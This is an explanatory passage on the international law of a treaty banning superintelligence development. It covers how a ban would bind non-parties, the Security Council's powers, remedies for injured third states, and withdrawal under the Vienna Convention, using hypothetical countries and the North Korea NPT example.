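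Advocates of a ban accept that some countries may refuse to join. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that the major powers announce that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives and act in self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same legal claim, and a treaty among the major powers would not strengthen it against a country that had not joined. The Security Council could help, because it may impose sanctions or authorise force against a threat to the peace without finding any breach of law, provided that none of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

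Ostria would not gain rights from the treaty either. If Norland ran a banned project and the model damaged both Westmark and Ostria, Westmark could complain that Norland had broken the ban. Ostria would have to show that Norland had been careless, or seek compensation for harm caused by a lawful activity. Ostria could rely on the ban only if it later became customary law.

A treaty may also allow its parties to withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. That would give members time to stay ahead if a country outside the treaty began to build. If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally does not permit it, unless the parties intended to allow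 it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

Once a valid withdrawal took effect, Norland could start a new run without breaching the ban, although it would still be responsible for any run it had begun before then. The other members might deny that the withdrawal was valid. Finke gives the example of North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate. In such a dispute, Westmark could not be sure that Norland was still bound, and if it took countermeasures and was mistaken, it would itself be in breach.
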